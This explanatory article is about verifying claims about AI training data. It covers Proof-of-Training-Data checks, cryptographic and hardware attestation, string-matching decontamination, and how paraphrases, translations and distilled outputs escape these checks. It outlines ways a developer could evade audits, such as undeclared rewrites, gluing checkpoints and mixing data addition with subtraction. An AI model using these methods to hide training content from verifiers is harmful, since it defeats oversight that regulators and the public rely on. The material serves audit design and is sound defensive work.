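# Rewritten training text and the verification of training data: paraphrase, translation and synthetic data

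## Training-data checks and what counts as the same text

Training-data verification means checking a developer's claims about the text used to train its AI model. The verifier might be a regulator, an auditor or a foreign government. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, sketched how governments could enforce rules on large training runs. He calls the two parties "Prover" and "Verifier", and says a rule might cover the content of the training data, such as whether it includes code for cybersecurity exploits. One difficulty with such rules is that the same knowledge can be worded in many ways, so a developer who keeps a document out of the data may still let in a paraphrase, a translation or another model's account of it.

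A language model predicts text. Its training data is a very large collection of documents, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, a computer runs the model on a batch of this text, measures the error in the model's predictions, and adjusts its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Nobody can read a list of source documents off the weights, and developers often don't publish one. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason for having auditors.

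Training-data checks often compare texts using hash functions or n-grams. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. The same file always gives the same number, a file that differs by one character gives an unrelated one, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find two files that share a number. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a dataset as a commitment, which fixes the contents without revealing them. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, so "the cat sat down" contains the 3-grams "the cat sat" and "cat sat down". Long n-grams help find copied passages because two people writing independently seldom write the same thirteen words in a row.

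### Why a developer leaves text out

Some filtering of training data is routine cleanup. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing near-duplicate passages, sexual material and personal information from the model's training data, and leaves filters aimed at individual harms for future work.

One argument for also removing dangerous biology from the training data is that teaching a trained model to refuse certain questions leaves the knowledge in its weights. If the weights are public, anyone can train the refusals away, often in a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (extra training on a small dataset). O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to stop the model from learning the material in the first place. They drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 biology documents and flagged every training document that contained two or more of the terms. In the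 strict version of the filter, they removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. In a milder version, they ran a small classifier on the flagged documents from the final phase and restored those it classified as harmless.

They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models did poorly on questions about biothreat-related biology but did as well as the unfiltered ones on everything else. These results held through up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on related text. However, the filtered models could still use the missing information if it was in the prompt. Developers of models for biological sequences have also filtered their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers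 of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and the makers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins.

All of this protection depends on the material really being absent. An outsider has only the developer's word for that.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

A developer who promises that a model never saw certain material is making two claims. The provenance claim is that the model was trained only on the declared dataset. The content claim is that this dataset contains nothing of the forbidden kind. Either claim can be true while the other is false. A developer can declare every document but overlook a forbidden one, or declare a clean dataset and also train on undeclared documents.

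Most of the technical work addresses the provenance claim through Proof-of-Training-Data, a protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. In Shavit's scheme, the verifier first establishes that the record of the training run is authentic, then examines it for broken rules.

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built the same division into a cryptographic system. To establish provenance, the developer publishes hashes of the dataset and the weights, with a zero-knowledge proof (one that reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement) that training on that dataset produced those weights. Someone else then supplies an audit function F. The developer runs F on the same hidden data and publishes the result with a proof that it was computed correctly. In their copyright audit, F extracts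 numerical features from every training image and compares them with the features of the rightsholder's work.

The proof guarantees that the developer ran F, but not that F is a good test. If F looks for exact strings, the developer can honestly report, and prove, that F found nothing in a dataset full of paraphrases.

Cryptographers say this openly. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes an authenticated dataset, excludes from its threat model a provider who freely chooses or forges the data, and describes the assumption as standard in work on proofs of training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which offers a similar certificate, warns against treating it as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or provenance. Confusion is more likely to arise later, when an official reads "verified training data" on a certificate and takes both claims as settled.

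*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses the hashes of all the documents to set the order in which a model must see its data, so altering one bit of one document scrambles the whole order. This sensitivity helps a verifier check a claim about provenance but is a handicap in checking a claim about content, because a model would still learn the same things from the altered document.

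The content claim also has two versions, which Choi and colleagues list as separate aims for a verifier: finding out whether a model trained on a particular item, and whether it trained on data from a disallowed category. A promise about a list of documents is easy to check, but also easy to keep without achieving much, because it doesn't cover paraphrases. A promise about a category does cover them, but someone has to decide what belongs in the category.

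### Three routes for a rewrite

A rewrite is any text that carries the content of another in different words. It can reach a model in three ways.

1. The rewrite is in the declared dataset. The provenance claim is true, the verifier may have the very text in hand, and the task is to recognize it.
2. The developer trains on the rewrite and does not declare it. The provenance claim is false, and the verifier has to discover that something is missing from the record.
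3. The rewrite arrives through a teacher's outputs. One model, the teacher, learned from the excluded text; the developer trains a second model, the student, on what the teacher produces. This is called distillation.

Removing the original text does not block route 1. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that after a developer deletes test questions, the training pipeline may still contain paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions, distilled samples and synthetic data that point to the answers.

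Rewording matters less on route 2, because a verifier who replays part of a training run and gets different weights has caught an undeclared document whether it was an original or a paraphrase. The difficulty is choosing which parts to replay. Choi and colleagues concede that their method would miss a modest amount of extra data confined to a few stretches of training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports near-certain detection of undeclared data while replaying only 1% of the training steps, provided that the additions are large enough to poison a model. Rewording matters more if the verifier has only the finished model and must probe it for traces of a text.

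Route 3 overlaps with the others, because a developer may or may not declare the teacher's outputs. It is listed separately because the teacher model does the rewriting, so no person has to rewrite a document. A verifier who traces the content to its source must look at the training data of a different model, perhaps from a different company, and the developer may know nothing about that data. A single project can use both a filtered dataset and a teacher. Beam's developers, for example, filtered their training data and, in the same pipeline, distilled two teachers into the final model. At least one of those teachers started from Beam's own filtered checkpoint, so the case is not evidence of a leak.

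### One fact in four wordings

The table compares a nineteen-word sentence, which states an invented fact about an invented town called Veldmoor, with three rewrites. "Long n-gram" here means thirteen consecutive words, the length OpenAI used when it searched GPT-3's training data for test questions.

| Version | Text | Hash matches the original? | Shares a 13-word run with it? | Reader learns the fact? |
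|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The clockmaker Ilse Tarn built the clock tower of Veldmoor in 1742 with money from the town's salt tax. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Veldmoor's salt tax paid for its clock tower, which Ilse Tarn, a maker of clocks, put up in 1742. | No | No (longest run: 2 words) | Yes |
| French translation | L'horlogère Ilse Tarn a bâti la tour de l'horloge de Veldmoor en 1742 avec l'argent de l'impôt municipal sur le sel. | No | No (longest run: 2 words) | Yes, if they read French |
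| Question and answer | Who put up Veldmoor's clock tower, when, and with what money? Ilse Tarn, a clockmaker, in 1742, out of the local salt tax. | No | No (longest run: 2 words) | Yes |

A text can also closely match the original's wording but convey different information. A copy with the year misprinted as 1724 shares an eleven-word run with the original, far longer than any run the rewrites share with it, but gives the wrong date.

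Real systems make the comparison on a larger scale and in much the same way. Liu and Sharma let a verifier ask whether a given sample was or was not in the training data. Their software slides a window of L tokens along the text and gives each window a number,

H = t₁·a^(L−1) + t₂·a^(L−2) + … + t_L (mod p),

where t₁ to t_L are the tokens, written as integers, a is a fixed base and p is a large prime. With toy values of L = 3, a = 10 and p = 97, the tokens 3, 1, 4 give 314 mod 97, which is 23. Swap the first two tokens and the result is 134 mod 97, or 37. The verifier computes the same numbers for the sample and looks for matches. Their example code uses a window of 32, which a sentence as short as the one about Veldmoor might not even fill. Asked about the original when only the French version was in the data, such a system would answer that the sample was not used. That is correct, and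 the model may know who built the tower.

"The same text" can mean the same bytes, largely the same words, or the same content, and a verifier has to choose one of these meanings. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) gives a workable definition of the same content. In the paper's terms, an exact duplicate of a test question contains it verbatim, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate may look quite different, but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. One of the paper's pairs is two Python functions that flatten a nested list. They share hardly a line, because one uses a stack and the other calls itself on each inner list.

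If the definition were applied to facts, a text would count as a duplicate if someone who had learned it could answer every question that can be answered from the original. A whole chapter on Veldmoor's public buildings might qualify, and a sentence that named the builder but omitted the date would qualify in part. Under any definition, someone would still have to decide how much overlap is too much.

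### Why most of the evidence comes from benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions on which researchers compare models. Contamination is the presence of those questions, or rewrites of them, in training data. Most knowledge about rewritten training text comes from the study of contamination, for three reasons. Benchmark questions have known answers, so researchers can measure the effect of a rewrite as a change in score. They can also publish the questions and their rewrites without releasing dangerous information. And companies want to know whether contamination has inflated their scores, which leads more people to study the problem than arms control does.

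Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned a model on synthetic rewrites of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, and its accuracy on the originals rose by about 20 percentage points. No one could run quite the same experiment on instructions for a pathogen and publish the materials. Even the biology results in *Deep Ignorance* rely on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test that experts wrote to cover harmless knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge.

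Benchmarks are an imperfect test of what a model learns from rewritten text. On MuSR, scores rose as much on the half of the questions that the model had not seen in any form as on the other half. The model had therefore learned something about handling that type of problem, and the gain is weak evidence about whether particular facts came through. Invented facts like those about Veldmoor are a better test of this, because a model has no other way of knowing them. Neither test is very informative about long technical documents, where a rewrite might keep the gist but lose the detail that makes the original dangerous.

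Contamination research also shows that rewriting is often innocent. *FLUX* (2026) reports screening about 62 million documents for exact and near-exact overlap with nine benchmarks and flagging 243. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 by meaning and estimated that about 4 items in 10,000 were semantic duplicates, roughly a hundred times FLUX's rate. The data and tests differ, so the ratio is only suggestive. But even after the Olmo team ran a standard decontamination, every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had a semantic duplicate in the data.

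Training data can contain many versions of the same content without anyone planting them. Thousands of programmers have explained how to flatten a list, many textbooks explain the same chemical reaction, and many newspapers report the same event. Developers also now routinely rewrite web text before training on it. Honest teams can miss even verbatim copies. The Olmo team reports scores on ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, but Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of its test questions verbatim in one of Olmo's training sets. The team has since corrected the error.

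## Checking a declared dataset against weight checkpoints

Searching a declared dataset for forbidden text is only useful if the developer trained on that dataset. Choi and colleagues designed their Proof-of-Training-Data protocol to test this. It builds on Proof-of-Learning, which Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to help settle disputes over who owns a model. In Proof-of-Learning, the trainer keeps checkpoints from the training run and the data used between them. A thief who copied only the final weights would not have these records. The verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training from the earlier one and compares the result with the later one.

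*SciCheck* (2026) notes that later researchers found ways to fake such a record for less than the cost of honest training. A developer with something to hide is also a harder opponent than a thief. Shavit points out that the developer knows the true record and might be willing to spend more on a false one than the original training cost. Choi and colleagues therefore aim for a protocol that no computationally feasible forgery could pass. They don't claim to have reached that goal, and they describe their tests as heuristics.

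### The transcript and the retraining test

The developer gives the verifier a training transcript, which contains the data in the order it was used in training, the training code and settings, and the checkpoints W₀, W₁, ..., up to the final weights. A segment is the training between two consecutive checkpoints, and Πᵢ is the data in segment i.

A developer could cheat by reporting checkpoints that training on the declared data would never produce, or by finding a second dataset that would lead to the same final weights. Most of the tests address the first kind of cheating, and a rule about random seeds, described below, addresses the second.

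The verifier could simply repeat the whole training run, but a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers it audits put together. The match would not be exact either, because small differences in hardware behaviour make two honest runs drift apart. So the verifier retrains selected segments and allows some tolerance. Starting from the reported checkpoint Wᵢ₋₁, the verifier trains on Πᵢ, arrives at new weights Ŵᵢ, and calculates

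error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the straight-line distance between two sets of weights. The numerator is the gap between the repeated result and the reported one. The denominator is the average distance that the weights travelled during the segment. If both versions moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.5 units apart, the error is 0.05. Dividing by the distance travelled lets the verifier compare an early segment, in which the weights move a lot, with a late one in which they barely move.

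The segment passes if the error is below a threshold ε. The verifier can set ε by retraining on the same data several times and measuring how much the results differ. Setting ε too high will let small additions to the data go undetected, and setting it too low will lead to false accusations.

### The memorization test

Retraining a segment takes as much compute as training it the first time. Choi and colleagues wanted a check that used little enough compute to run on every segment, so they based one on the tendency of language models to temporarily overfit to text they have just been trained on.

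The test uses the model's loss on a text, a number that is high when the model predicts the text badly. The memorization score of a document d at checkpoint W is

M(d, W) = (average loss of W on held-out texts) − (loss of W on d),

where the held-out texts come from the same dataset but the developer did not train on them. The jump in memorization over segment i is

Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁).

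Suppose the average held-out loss falls from 3.2 to 3.1 during a segment, while the loss on the sentence about Veldmoor's clock tower falls from 3.3 to 2.7. The memorization score rises from −0.1 to 0.4, a jump of 0.5. The model improved much more on this sentence than on text in general, which suggests that the sentence was in that segment's data.

In GPT-2 and in Pythia, a family of open models, average memorization of a segment's data was highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment and then faded. The effect was clearer in larger models. In the smallest Pythia model, it was weak by the end of training.

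The verifier can use this to check the declared order of the data. They sample about 1% of the documents in a segment and count how many have a jump above the median for the whole dataset. If the declared order were false, each document would have an even chance of being above the median, and 65 or more out of 100 would be above it only about 0.2% of the time.

A similar comparison can reveal data subtraction, in which the developer claims to have trained on more documents than it did. The verifier finds the 10th percentile of the held-out texts' jumps and measures what share of the segment's documents fall below it. Skipped documents should behave like held-out texts, so about a tenth of them will fall below that value. If 2% of the segment's documents do, the developer skipped at most about 0.02/0.10, or 20%, of the segment. Because this is an upper estimate, a high value is a reason to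 retrain the segment but doesn't prove that anything is missing.

These new tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. For each segment, the verifier runs the model on four samples, each 1% of the segment's size. Running a model on a text takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so the total is 4 × 0.01 × ⅓ ≈ 0.013 of the training compute. In a run with 18 equal segments, retraining two of them would add another 11%.

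### A seed made from the data

Training starts from random weights and takes the documents in random order. If developers could choose this randomness freely, they could start from weights already close to the ones they wanted to end with, or construct documents that push the weights in a chosen direction. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues require the random seed to be

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r),

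where H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are all the documents, ∘ joins two strings end to end, and r is a 32-bit number that lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. Public random-number generators turn s into the starting weights and the order of the documents.

Suppose a developer trains on a dataset that contains the French sentence about Veldmoor, then declares a dataset with a soup recipe in its place. Changing that one document changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and the order of the data. When the verifier calculates the starting weights from the declared dataset, they don't match W₀. To repair the transcript, the developer would have to find another dataset and seed that led to the same checkpoints. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is infeasible for large models.

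The rule does not detect a rewrite made before training. A developer who translates the sentence, puts the translation in the dataset and then calculates the seed has followed the rule, and everything will match.

### Experiments with undeclared data

Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight GPT-2 model on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The run lasted 18,000 steps and covered about 8.8 billion tokens. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments of roughly 490 million tokens each.

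They then simulated data addition, in which a developer trains on the declared dataset plus other data. They added data to one segment (the 1st, 10th or 18th), either 50% more text from OpenWebText or 5% more from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The memorization test showed no difference between these runs and the honest ones, because the developer had trained on every document the verifier could sample.

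Two other checks did detect the additions. The distance between neighbouring checkpoints was suspiciously large at the altered segment. When the researchers retrained that segment on the declared data alone, the result was further from the reported checkpoint than honest repeats of the training were from one another. In a smaller test on a Pythia model with 70 million weights, retraining also detected an addition of one thirty-second of a segment.

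Even the 5% addition amounts to about 25 million tokens, or roughly two hundred books. A small collection of specialist papers would be much harder to detect. Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors (hidden behaviours that a rare input triggers), because it misses small additions.

The protocol does better against cruder forgeries. In a gluing attack, the developer reports the beginning of an innocent run and the end of a different one, which could hide a long period of training on forbidden text. The weights jump at the join, and the later checkpoints show no memorization of the documents declared before it. A developer might try to smooth the jump by inserting averages of the two sets of weights, but these artificial checkpoints fail the memorization test.

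The authors list several other weaknesses:

- A developer could combine addition with subtraction, so that a segment contains the right number of documents and the weights move by a normal amount.
- A developer could misreport the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to disguise a large change in the weights.
- The seed rule doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own training material as it goes, because nobody can hash the data in advance.
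- The verifier needs hardware that can approximately reproduce the developer's training, and in the basic version also needs to see the data, code and weights.

Reinforcement learning is a serious omission now that it is a normal part of building a language model.

### The three routes under this protocol

A declared rewrite passes every test because the transcript is true. If the French sentence is in the declared dataset, its hash is part of the seed, its memorization score will probably jump in the right segment, and retraining will reproduce the reported checkpoint within the usual noise. The tests may give the verifier good evidence that the model learned from the sentence, but they don't show that the sentence has the same content as an excluded document. To find that out, the verifier has to search the declared data by meaning.

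An undeclared rewrite is a data addition. The verifier can't calculate a memorization score for a text they don't have. Knowing the excluded original helps only if training on the rewrite also lowers the model's loss on the original, which is a question about the memorization of fuzzy duplicates. The remaining checks are looking for unusual weight changes and retraining. Neither depends on the wording of the hidden text, but both require the verifier to examine the right segment of training.

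With distillation, the tests pass if the developer declares the teacher's outputs, and undeclared outputs are an ordinary data addition. The seed rule prevents the developer from secretly starting from the weights of a model already trained on the excluded text. But a model can learn from a teacher's outputs without sharing any of the teacher's weights, and tracing the content to its source would require a second transcript, from whoever trained the teacher.

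### The chance of catching an undeclared rewrite

Suppose that a run has 18 segments, that three of them contain undeclared text, and that the verifier retrains two at random. Suppose also that retraining always exposes an altered segment. The verifier misses the hidden text only if both choices come from the 15 clean segments, so the chance of detection is

1 − (15/18 × 14/17) = 1 − 210/306 ≈ 31%.

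The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Segments retrained | Cost, as a share of training | Undeclared text in 1 segment | Undeclared text in 3 segments | Undeclared text in 9 segments | Declared rewrites only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% | 17% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 11% | 11% | 31% | 76% | 0% |
| 6 | 33% | 33% | 73% | 99.5% | 0% |
| 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

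A real verifier would do better than this by first retraining segments with unusual weight changes, but would do worse if an addition were too small to distinguish from the noise. Neither affects the last column, because retraining on a declared rewrite reproduces the reported weights.

Random sampling takes less compute when the verifier checks shorter stretches of training. Liu and Sharma object that a correct pattern of memorization doesn't rule out undeclared data, and they record every training step instead. After each update, their software multiplies the weights by fixed narrow matrices, hashes the much smaller result and adds the hash to a signed chain of records, along with hashes of that step's data. The verifier can then challenge individual steps. With recording, training a model with 2 billion weights took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

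If each step has an independent 1% chance of being replayed, a developer who adds undeclared text to 300 steps has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of escaping detection, compared with 97% for one who adds it to three steps. The system also relies on a protected program on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge its behaviour or alter it unnoticed.

### What cryptographic proofs establish

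The checks described so far can require a developer to reveal its data and weights. Zero-knowledge proofs are meant to avoid that. *ZKBoost* (2026) contains a clear example of what such a proof can state. The developer publishes commitments to a dataset D and a model, and then proves that it knows a dataset matching the commitment for which

model = TrainXGB(D).

TrainXGB is the training procedure for XGBoost, which builds collections of decision trees. This is purely a claim about provenance, and it leaves open what the documents in D are about.

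Proving the same thing about a language model takes much more computation. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights, a twelfth the size of the GPT-2 model above, and they consider such methods usually too slow to be practical. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes this work as only beginning to produce prototypes.

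*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed by covering only fine-tuning that updates a small set of added weights. It reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving time per training step. The proof is meant to show that the released model came from a public starting model, through a declared procedure, on a committed dataset, and that no data source exceeded its quota. The paper includes material on unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing, so its figures need independent confirmation. The quotas limit only how much text comes from each labelled source, so a paraphrase from a permitted source counts towards that source's quota like any other text.

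Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, avoid proving the training steps at all. An authority such as a hospital signs a description of an approved dataset, including a hash-like commitment to its contents. The model's provider then proves that

1. the signature on the description is valid;
2. ΔW = W − W₀, where W₀ are the weights before fine-tuning and W the weights after;
3. for each layer, the provider correctly multiplied ΔW by a list of numbers derived from the signed description;
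4. the proof belongs to this particular question and answer.

The paper says that this ties the model to the approved dataset. But the second and third statements are arithmetic that would hold for any two sets of weights, whatever the provider trained on. The listed relations show that the provider has a signed dataset description and a committed change in weights, but they don't show whether the dataset caused the change. A provider might satisfy them after training on an undeclared rewrite or on the undeclared original.

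In *zkLLMPoT*, the developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some text sequences, and the developer proves the model's loss on them. The computation required doesn't depend on the length of training, and the authors report 131 seconds of proving time at 13 billion weights for the operations they covered. The proof contains no statement about a training dataset, but an auditor who suspects that a particular rewrite was used could choose it as a test sequence and get a proven loss for it without seeing the weights. Deciding whether a low loss means that the model trained on the text would require a membership test.

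### What secure hardware attests

Another approach is to run the computation in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip signs a report of which program it ran and on which inputs. The verifier trusts the signature because they trust the chip's manufacturer.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, use this to attest operations on large language models and their datasets, on Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 chips. Each report contains hashes of the inputs and outputs, and asserts a definite relation between them:

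- *Preprocessing:* the processed dataset is the output of a given program run on the original dataset.
- *Attribute distribution:* a set of statistics, such as word frequencies, is the output of a given program run on the dataset.
- *Training:* the model is the output of a training program run on this dataset, with these settings, this architecture and this tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens).
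- *Fine-tuning:* the new model is the output of a known procedure run on the old model and, where there is one, an additional dataset.

A developer could use the preprocessing report to prove that it had run a published filter for dangerous biology, so the verifier would not have to take its word for it. The verifier would know that the training data contained only what the filter let through, including any paraphrase it missed. Chaining this report to a training report would connect the filtered dataset to the model.

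The authors tested the training report on the same small size of GPT-2 that Choi and colleagues used. Overhead was below 11% for common operations, but some dataset checks were much slower. When the system left a collection of books on disk and hashed each record while reading it, computing statistics on the collection took 577 minutes instead of 332. When the collection was loaded into protected memory, hashing added only a few seconds. The guarantees do not cover physical attacks on the hardware or attacks that extract secrets from side effects such as timing.

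Older hardware can't do all this. According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), training a large model entirely inside a protected processor is often impractical, because the heavy computation needs graphics chips that lack the protection. The paper's system runs the heavy computation on an ordinary chip and has the protected processor recompute a random sample of it. This has the same sampling problem as the retraining test, although the stretches involved are much smaller.

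An attested audit can also cover only the finished model. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), an auditor and a regulator agree on test code and questions, and the hardware certifies the result of running them on a particular model. "Audit dataset" in that paper means the test questions, and the certificate does not cover training data.

All of these methods let a verifier learn more about a dataset without taking possession of it, and Shavit proposes a way to add a content check. The developer first reports hashes of its transcript. Later it loads the real data onto an isolated cluster of computers that both sides trust, where the verifier checks the hashes, tests the transcript and runs programs that look for broken rules. Shavit also suggests that verifiers could keep some of their tests secret, since the developer has to commit to the transcript before learning what they are. He means this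 to catch forged transcripts, but it could also help against declared rewrites, because a developer who had reworded a document to get past one known search would not know which others the verifier would run.

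## String matching against a list of excluded documents

A verifier who can run programs on the declared dataset might begin by searching it for the wording of the excluded documents. Developers have run similar searches on their own data for years to find leaked test questions and delete duplicate web pages. The methods differ in how much wording two texts must share to count as a match.

### Three matching rules

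For GPT-3, OpenAI searched for runs of thirteen words that appeared in both a test set and the training data, ignoring capital letters and punctuation (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). When it found a match, it cut out the thirteen words and a window of 200 characters around them, and usually kept the rest of the document. It had first deleted whole documents, but this removed entire books because of one quoted line. It also ignored any run that appeared in more than ten training documents, because most of these were stock phrases or legal boilerplate. That exemption would be unsuitable for a verifier, because it would miss an excluded text that eleven websites had copied.

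Even with an exact search, someone has to check that it ran properly. A bug let long documents such as books through the filter, and OpenAI decided that retraining the model would cost too much.

For GPT-4, OpenAI compared characters instead of words. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the developers removed all spaces and symbols, picked three random 50-character stretches from each test question, and flagged the question if any of them appeared in the training data. They acknowledge that a small difference between two texts can hide a match. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) still describes this kind of overlap as standard practice. Its search program looks for the 50-character stretch starting at each word of a question, and labels the question "clean" if it finds less than 20% of these stretches and "dirty" if it finds 80% or more.

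MinHash compares whole documents, and developers mostly use it to remove near-copies. It estimates the Jaccard similarity of two documents. If A and B are the sets of n-grams in the two documents, then

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of n-grams they share divided by the number of different n-grams in the two together. Identical documents have a similarity of 1, and documents with no n-gram in common have a similarity of 0.

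Calculating J for every pair of documents in a large dataset would take too long, so MinHash estimates it. A hash function gives each n-gram an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each document. Each distinct n-gram across two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number. The documents have the same minimum exactly when the n-gram with the smallest number appears in both, so the chance that their minimums match is J. Repeating this with k different hash functions gives k minimums per document, and the share of them that match is an estimate of J.

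*SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a cleaned collection of Somali web pages, uses three-word runs and 64 hash functions. At J = 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.06. To avoid comparing every pair, the software splits the 64 minimums into 16 groups of four and looks further only at documents that agree on a whole group. The chance of this is

1 − (1 − J⁴)¹⁶.

It then calculates J exactly for the remaining pairs and treats them as duplicates if J is at least 0.80. Developers of other datasets choose different settings. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses runs of five characters and 112 hash functions, but the same threshold of 0.8.

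### Janet's ducks

In one test question from GSM-8K, a set of mathematical word problems, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18 a day. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a reworded version with the same numbers and answer. "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" becomes "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day", and the rest changes to about the same degree.

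The original question has 52 words and therefore 40 runs of thirteen words, none of which occurs in the rewrite. The longest runs that the two versions share, "muffins for her friends" and "at the farmers' market", have four words each, so lowering the limit from thirteen words to five would still find no match. Changing one word in the middle of a text breaks all thirteen of the 13-word runs that include it, and this rewrite seldom leaves more than three words in a row unchanged.

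The other two rules do no better.

| Rule | Needed for a match | Found in the duck questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 13 words in a row | 4 words in a row |
| GPT-4 | 50 characters in a row, without spaces or symbols | 20 characters in a row |
| MinHash, as in *SomaliWeb v1* | Jaccard similarity of 0.80 | Jaccard similarity of 0.05 |

The original has 48 different three-word runs and the rewrite has 52. They share five, so the Jaccard figure is 5 / (48 + 52 − 5) = 5/95. By the formula above, the software would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of examining the pair further.

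MinHash also matches texts with different meanings. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues used it on runs of five words or tokens, with a second check on the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other. The near-duplicates they found included two nearly identical flight advertisements, one for Halifax to Basel and the other for Kahului to Dubrovnik. Much of what they found was computer-generated text like this, in which only names, places and dates changed. A verifier cares about these small differences, as with the misprinted date in the Veldmoor example.

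A search that allows some variation in the words finds a few more matches than exact matching. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes one in which a run of ten tokens can match another that is similar but not identical. Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 test questions, and the looser search found 36 more. But it still compares the text one short run at a time, so it is unlikely to help with a rewrite that reorders whole sentences.

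### Training on reworded test questions

The duck question comes from an experiment that made this weakness widely known. Yang and colleagues used a language model to reword or translate questions from the benchmarks GSM-8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and HumanEval (164 Python programming problems). They checked the results with a string matcher and had the model redo any that the matcher flagged. They then fine-tuned other models on the rewrites and tested them on the original questions.

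The table gives their results for models with 13 billion weights. Llama 2 is an open model from Meta, and CodeLlama is a version of it for programming. All scores are percentages.

| Model and benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on reworded questions | After fine-tuning on translated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, MMLU | 54.8 | 85.9 | 80.9 (Chinese) |
| CodeLlama, HumanEval | 36.0 | 81.1 | 48.2 (the programming language C) |
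| Llama 2, GSM-8K | 28.7 | 95.3 | not reported |

A much smaller model beat GPT-4's HumanEval score at the time, 67.0, after training on rewritten test questions that a string matcher had not flagged. Fine-tuning on the original questions gave scores of 100 on all three benchmarks, so the rewrites provided most, but not all, of the benefit of the originals.

The MMLU scores in the table are for questions whose answer options were also reworded or translated. When the researchers reworded only the question, the score was 89.9. They tried both versions because answer options can cause false matches. For example, two unrelated algebra questions may both have the options "True, True", "False, False" and so on.

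Translating the Python problems into C helped much less than rewording them in Python. Training on five programming languages together raised the score to 67.1. Yang and colleagues suggest that seeing a program in several languages helps the model learn that the versions do the same thing.

Two details of the experiment affect how much can be concluded from the scores. The models trained on the rewritten MMLU questions for 16 epochs, or complete passes. On both MMLU and GSM-8K, the original models saw five solved examples in the prompt before each question ("5-shot"), while the fine-tuned models saw none ("0-shot"). The before and after scores are therefore not strictly comparable, but this difference is unlikely to explain the gains, because solved examples would normally help a model.

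A more serious gap is that Yang and colleagues did not fine-tune a comparison model on the same number of similar questions from outside the test set. Their results therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the content of the questions and how much from practice with the format. In the MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, scores rose just as much on questions the model had never seen in any form.

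### The LLM decontaminator

Yang and colleagues also built a detector for rewrites, which they call the LLM decontaminator. It works in two steps.

1. For each test question, the program searches the training data for the k most similar items. It does this with embeddings, vectors that represent texts so that texts of similar meaning lie close together.
2. A strong language model, such as GPT-4, reads the question alongside each of those k items and answers whether the item is a rewrite of it.

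The first step saves money. CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises generated by an OpenAI model, has about 20,000 items. Comparing every one with all 164 HumanEval problems would take more than 3 million GPT-4 judgments. Yang and colleagues set k to 1 for this dataset, so GPT-4 made only 164 judgments.

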